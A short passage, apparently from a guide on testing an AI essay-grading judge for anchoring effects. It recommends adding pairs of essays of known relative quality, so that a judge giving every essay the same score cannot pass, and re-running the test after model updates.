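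A judge that gave every essay a 7 would pass all of these checks. The operator should therefore include some pairs of works in which one is known to be better, such as an essay and a copy with errors added, and confirm that the judge still ranks them correctly when given the instruction. The operator should also repeat the whole test when the provider updates the model, since further training can change how an anchor affects it.
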